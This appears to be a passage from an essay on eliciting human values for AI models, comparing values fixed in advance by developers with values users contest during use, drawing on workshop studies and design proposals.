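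The model correctly gave another participant a 5 for national security after combining his interest in strategy games with his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school. But it failed to connect a third person's meditation with his love of nature. Users can't easily tell good inferences from bad ones, because the model can give a plausible reason for either.

Even an accurate value can lead to bad advice in a new situation. One researcher in Arzberger and colleagues' workshops asked a model how to handle distress among study participants. According to the model's response, leaving out people in a mental health crisis would conflict with the "lived experience" approach because it would exclude certain experiences. That follows from the approach if nothing else matters, but someone interviewed about the importance of lived experience might not think to mention an exception for people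 in crisis.

The trial of Moral Graph Elicitation doesn't settle the question either, because nobody tested how a model used the values. A stronger test would have a model predict people's decisions in situations they hadn't discussed, then compare its predictions with what they decided. The model should also be able to give "don't know" as an answer.

On current evidence, values drawn from someone's conversations are useful for a first guess about their opinions, but a poor basis for acting on their behalf without asking, particularly when a mistake would be hard to undo.

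### Values fixed in advance or contested in use

If a model will sometimes apply values badly, developers could try to prevent this before training or let users correct it during conversations.

The case for fixing some values in advance is strongest for people who never talk to the system. When a tax office's network selects a taxpayer's return, the taxpayer can't change the network's settings and may not know it exists. Umbrello and van de Poel would make fairness a requirement for any acceptable design, so the office couldn't sacrifice it to detect more fraud. They also point out that stakeholders may not express an important value and that designers may overlook some stakeholders. A list of values written beforehand at least reminds designers of the usual problems with AI.

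Fixed limits can also protect users from what they want at the time. A person with delusions may object strongly when a chatbot won't agree with them. If the chatbot treats every objection as a correction to its values, it will become more dangerous to the people who most need it to be careful.

Arzberger and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest a model's values while using it, because values depend on context and training a model on the combined preferences of many people hides their disagreements. No developer could anticipate what twelve researchers in different fields would count as good evidence, but each researcher could recognise a bad answer. Developers can also let users change a model's behaviour without retraining it, for example with software that adds a user's choices to the model's instructions, or that has the model write several answers and filters them.

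Not all users are willing to do this work. Participants with more technical experience were readier to experiment and troubleshoot, while one participant said they weren't interested in learning prompting tricks. If good behaviour depends on users' corrections, skilled and persistent people will get better models than everyone else. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They want participation to be optional, and they hold developers responsible for a system's defaults and harms whether or not users take part.

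To contest a value, people also have to hold on to their own view, which was hard for the participant who doubted his concern for national security. Yun and colleagues suggest that a system should collect the person's opinion before showing its own conclusion, display the messages it relied on, and list reasons against the conclusion as well as for it. These steps would slow people down and could be tiresome in a tool for booking trains, but they make more sense when a model is used to tell someone what they care about.

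The two approaches are compatible if they govern different decisions. A historian can reasonably choose which countries a model's examples come from, since a poor choice mostly affects the historian's own work, but shouldn't be able to turn off protections for the people named in an archive. Some decisions are harder to classify because they could affect both the user and other people, such as one workshop participant's proposed control for choosing which moral standards a model should prioritize.

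Fixed limits can also be wrong, so people need a way to change them. The monitoring that Umbrello and van de Poel recommend could provide one if developers treated users' complaints as evidence for the next version. A single user couldn't remove a limit by arguing with the model, but a thousand similar complaints might lead the developer to reconsider it. The developer would still have to look for people like the taxpayer, who can't complain in a conversation because they aren't part of one.
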